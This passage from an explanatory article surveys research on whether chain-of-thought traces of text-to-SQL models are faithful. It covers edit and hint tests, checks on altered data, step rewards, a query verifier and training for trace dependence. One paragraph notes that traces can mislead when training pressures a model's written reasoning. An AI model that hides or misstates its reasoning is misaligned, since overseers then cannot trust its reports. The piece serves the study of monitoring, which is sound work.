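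Finally, traces may become training data for another model, usually after a filter that checks only the query's result. Zhang, Fan and colleagues examined 500 of their training traces by hand and found redundant steps, such as duplicate joins, in 184. Redundant steps mostly waste space, but false reasons do more harm. The earlier trace contains the false claim that no customer orders twice, yet it would pass the filter because its query is right. A model trained on it may later repeat the claim about another shop and use it to justify counting rows.

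### Whether an untested trace is worth reading

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not an explanation unless someone has checked it further. They set three conditions for a faithful trace: its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on those steps, and the steps must include all the relevant causes. The last two conditions correspond closely to dependence and disclosure.

They base their case partly on experiments like those on hints and edited steps, and partly on how language models compute. A model does many computations in parallel, but a trace presents steps one at a time. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 times 12 is 144 and also recognise the problem from similar ones. Its trace would probably mention only one of these routes, and deleting that step might not change the answer because the model could still reach it by the other.

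This argument shows only that a trace will be incomplete. A short account can omit most of a computation and still be right about why the model chose `order_date`. Barez and colleagues accept this, and don't require a trace to match the internal computation piece by piece. They are concerned that people don't check traces. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning present it as a way to make a model interpretable. They would keep using traces for communication, but would not treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer.

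The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* questions what the chain-of-thought (CoT) experiments measure. Many of them test whether the answer depends on the written text alone. But a model that finds a question easy may work out the answer internally, then write both the trace and the answer from that work. Editing the trace would then not change the answer, even though the original trace was accurate.

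The essay compares the edit test to asking a person which language people mostly speak in Paris, then having a machine take over their voice. The machine makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and switches off just before the last word. If the person then says "French", they contradict the speech but give the true answer. The 'Bakery' edit puts a SQL model in the same position. If the model goes back to 'Grocery', its query doesn't follow the trace but gives the manager what they need.

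The essay also gives a positive reason to read traces. Some problems take more sequential steps than a model can do before it writes the next token. On these problems, the model has to write something in the text to carry a result from one stage to the next. This text is usually ordinary language, which is far easier to read than activations. According to the essay, traces still leave things out, and they should be expected to mislead when training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. The Google run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning fits that prediction.

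For SQL, this argument is strongest for queries that need several stages, but even then it doesn't show that any particular sentence matters. A trace may contain one result that the query needs among reasons that had no effect.

The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Both expect traces to omit things, and neither recommends trusting them blindly. They differ mainly on how to treat an untested trace, which should depend on the consequences of a mistake. An analyst looking for a bug can use the trace to decide where to look and lose only a few minutes if it is false, because the next step is to check the query anyway. A false trace is riskier for a manager who approves a figure because of it, since the manager may never check anything else.

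### Checks in order of cost

Running the query takes almost no effort and exposes queries that fail or return nothing, but it often misses wrong queries whose results look believable. Of the 65 wrong answers from Ipeirotis and Zheng's tool users, 34 came from queries that ran and returned a believable result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query for names containing "Adam" anywhere, which also matches Douglas Adams, and got 39 instead of 21.

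Asking a related question takes little extra effort. Rai, Weiland and colleagues suggest this for people who can't read SQL, though they did not test it. The manager could ask for a list of the customers who bought groceries in 2025 as well as the count. If the list has 12 names and the count is 15, at least one query is wrong. If both give 15, the manager has learned less, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

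A more thorough check is to run the query on altered copies of the data. In training, a program can compare the results with those of a reference query, but nobody has a reference query for a new question. The manager can still choose changes whose effect is obvious in advance. The table shows how four such changes would affect the results of the right query and three mistaken ones.

| Change to the copy | Right query | Counts orders | Counts rows | Leaves out the year |
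|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer already in the count places another order in 2025, for rice | No change | +1 | +1 | No change |
| An order from 2025 that includes rice gains flour as well | No change | No change | +1 | No change |
| A new customer buys rice on 1 January 2026 | No change | No change | No change | +1 |
| A new customer buys rice in 2025 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The first three changes each expose at least one mistake, but the last exposes none. A tester therefore has to think of possible mistakes before choosing the changes. The manager can decide what should happen to the count without knowing any SQL, though someone else may have to set up the copy.

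Comparing the trace with the query can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. For example, if the trace includes a step to remove cancelled orders but the query has no such filter, the comparison reveals the omission even when none of the altered copies of the database contains a cancelled order. The comparison requires someone who reads SQL or a program that can match prose to code. For other readers, software like SQLucid can describe the query in plain English, and they can compare that description with the trace. Where the two differ, the description is more reliable because it comes from the query that runs. Readers will still miss a mistake that appears in both.

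Editing a sample of traces takes the most work, because the model has to generate many answers again and someone has to score them. The results apply to the model as a whole, so a team needs to do this only once for each version. They can also guide how people read later traces. For example, if queries changed to match 90% of edits to the reasoning about joins but only 20% of edits to the reasoning about filters (invented figures), an analyst could give more weight to the reasons stated for joins than to those for filters.

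Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything in the model's training, and that this alone may make the model behave oddly. A clumsy version of the harmless rewording used as a control can cause the same problem. Hint tests also belong at this level, since they measure a tendency of the model.

### Steps that the database can run

Some of this checking becomes easier if the steps are themselves SQL. The model in *Reward-SQL* builds its query from common table expressions, which are named partial queries that later parts can use like tables. For the manager's question, it could write:

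```sql
WITH grocery_orders AS (
  SELECT DISTINCT oi.order_id
  FROM order_items AS oi
  JOIN products AS p ON p.product_id = oi.product_id
  WHERE p.category = 'Grocery'
),
orders_2025 AS (
  SELECT order_id, customer_id
  FROM orders
  WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
    AND order_date < '2026-01-01'
)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)
FROM orders_2025 AS o
JOIN grocery_orders AS g ON g.order_id = o.order_id;
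```

An analyst can run `grocery_orders` alone and check that its orders contain groceries. The model also writes a short reason before each part of the query. Rossiello and colleagues' traces also had steps that ran, but their final query was separate and did not have to follow those steps. Here the parts belong to the final query, so if someone changes 'Grocery' to 'Bakery' in the first part, the database will count bakery customers, whatever the model would have done.

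This guarantee covers only the SQL. The reason written before a part of the query can still be false, and a part can be in the query without affecting the result. The chain also doesn't show why the model chose 'Grocery', so it doesn't provide disclosure.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues first had a larger model rewrite reference queries as chains, which gave them 51,996 training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these and then used reinforcement learning with a score for each step. To obtain the scores, they had the fine-tuned model complete partial chains many times and recorded how often the final result was right:

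$$\sigma_i = P(\text{right result} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,i)$$

If six of eight completions from a partial chain succeed, its score is 0.75. A separate model learned to predict these scores. During training, every token in step $i$ of a chain with $d$ steps received a reward of

$$A_i = R_{\text{out}} + \sum_{k=i}^{d}\frac{\sum_{j\le k} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j\le k} w_j}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right result and 0 otherwise, $s_j$ is the predicted score after step $j$, and $w_j$ gives more weight to partial chains the model wrote with more certainty. The training then compares these rewards across a group of attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, but here they can differ between steps of the same attempt, so a sound step can fare better than a later mistake.

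The score measures how often a step leads to success, which is not quite the same as whether the step is sound. For example, an unnecessary but harmless join can score well. The formula also adds a term for every remaining step. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a four-step chain receives twice as much from this sum as the first step of a two-step chain, which could encourage models to add unnecessary steps.

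Here are the results on BIRD's development questions, with one query per question:

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct generation | 63.6% |
| Free-form reasoning | 64.2% |
| Chained steps, imitation only | 63.2% |
| Chained steps, reward for the result only | 62.6% |
| Chained steps, reward for the result and each step | 66.0% |

The full method beat direct generation by 2.4 points, or about 37 questions. Chains without step rewards did slightly worse than direct generation, so writing the query as a chain does not explain this gain. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for both reward settings, but the score is still higher with step rewards (61.8%) than without them (59.6%).

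Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the model wrote 32 reasoning chains and the scoring model chose one, but the time per question rose from 0.8 to 12.3 seconds. Generating the step scores took about 18 hours on one server, and training the scoring model took 28 GPU-hours. The finished queries run only slightly slower than the reference queries, averaging 230 milliseconds compared with 210.

The remaining mistakes are a reason to keep checking. The full method with eight chains reduced references to things that don't exist in the schema from 96 cases with the original Qwen3-8B to 6, but mistakes in handling missing values rose from 22 to 52. A query that refers to a nonexistent column usually fails, while one that mishandles missing values can run and return a believable number.

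### Judging the query without its trace

A team that doesn't trust traces can have software judge the query by other signals. The verifier in *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes each query with 67 named features, such as whether the question is ambiguous, whether the schema supports the join, and whether the SQL contains `DISTINCT`. A small set of decision trees then estimates the chance that the query is right. Despite its name, the verifier does not read the model's reasoning. Anyone who questions an estimate can look up the features and the evidence behind them.

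TraceSQL was trained on 2,000 queries and tested on 1,521 others from 11 new databases. It judged 62.5% correctly, compared with 57.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to do the same job. The results for each database imply that 57% of the queries were right, so approving every one would have scored about the same as that larger model. About 68% of the queries TraceSQL approved were right. The undergraduates' approvals had raised the share of right queries from 57% to 64%, on different questions and with a different model.

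TraceSQL also rejected about 40% of BIRD's reference queries. Some reference queries are wrong, but probably not that many, so a team that blocked every rejected query would lose a lot of good ones. TraceSQL would be more useful for deciding which queries a person should check first. Its features come partly from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. An organisation that chose a small model to keep its questions and schema in-house would have to replace those two models with ones it can run itself.

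### Training a model to depend on its trace

Another approach is to change the model so that its answer depends more on what it writes. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, did this for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic and general questions but not on SQL. The method turns a form of the edit test into training data:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
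2. A program replaces one step with a true but irrelevant fact from the same subject area.
3. The model continues from there, and the program measures how much less likely the original answer has become.
4. If the fall is moderate, the new trace becomes a training example. Small falls suggest that the model ignored the change, and very large ones usually come from gibberish.
5. The model trains only on the text after the replaced step, with more weight on examples where the fall was larger.

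The comparison models were fine-tuned on answers alone. In the table, "dependence" is the average drop in the log-probability of the original answer after the replacement. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer.

| Model | GSM8K: dependence | GSM8K: accuracy | StrategyQA: dependence | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
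| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

After training, the answers depended more on the written steps in every case. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a step made the answer about 1.8 times less likely on average before training and about 3.8 times less likely after. The largest relative gains were on StrategyQA, where the steps had hardly affected the answers before. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's nine-point drop on GSM8K is hard to dismiss because the two error ranges they print do not overlap.

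Part of the gain may come from the choice of comparison models. Lobo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers alone can weaken a model's dependence on its trace, so the comparison models may have depended on their traces less than models without fine-tuning would have. The models that showed the gain might also have learned to react specifically to misplaced facts, but their dependence also rose when the researchers cut the trace short and inserted nothing.

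For the examples with the most weight, the program adds the correct answer after the disrupted trace, even if the steps no longer lead to it. This should protect accuracy, but it may also teach the model to reach a right answer that its trace doesn't support, which would work against the method's purpose.

The method needs no human labels, but it needs a new continuation for every step it tests, so a five-step trace requires five. To adapt it to SQL, a team would need replacements that fit a schema, such as a true statement about a table the question doesn't concern. If the method succeeded, the model would also follow its trace when the trace was wrong. If the trace wrongly set the category to 'Bakery', the model would write the wrong query, while a model that depended less on its trace might have used 'Grocery' without showing the change. A careful reader may prefer a mistake that is visible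 in the trace, but a manager who never reads traces would be worse off.

The completeness condition from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* is a stricter target. A SQL model could be made to meet it by hiding the question and schema while it writes the query, so that it can get their details only from the trace. The trace would then have to include the exact table names, column names and stored values that the query needs. This would make the trace longer and slower to write, and any omission could break the query. Even then, the trace could leave out where its details came from.

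### Matching the use to the test

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model worked. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a medical model might recognise a diagnosis from similar cases and explain it with textbook knowledge, and that the explanation would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. A student can likewise learn from a good explanation of `DISTINCT` even if the model would have written the same query without it. But an auditor who wants to know where a figure came from needs a trace that reflects how the model produced the query.

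| Use | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching SQL | A right query and sound steps, whether or not the model used them | Run the query on altered copies of the data, and have someone who knows SQL check the steps |
| Debugging | The query depends on the suspected step or part of the prompt | Change only that step or part and see whether the query changes |
| Approving a figure | A right query, and agreement if the reader uses the trace to learn what the query does | Run the query on altered copies, then compare it with the trace |
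| Keeping an audit record | Dependence and disclosure, plus enough information to repeat the run | Run edit tests and hint tests on each model version, and repeat a sample of runs from the stored prompts, settings and data |
| Training another model | Right queries, sound steps and agreement | Take a random sample of examples that passed the result filter, compare each trace with its query, and check the reasons given |
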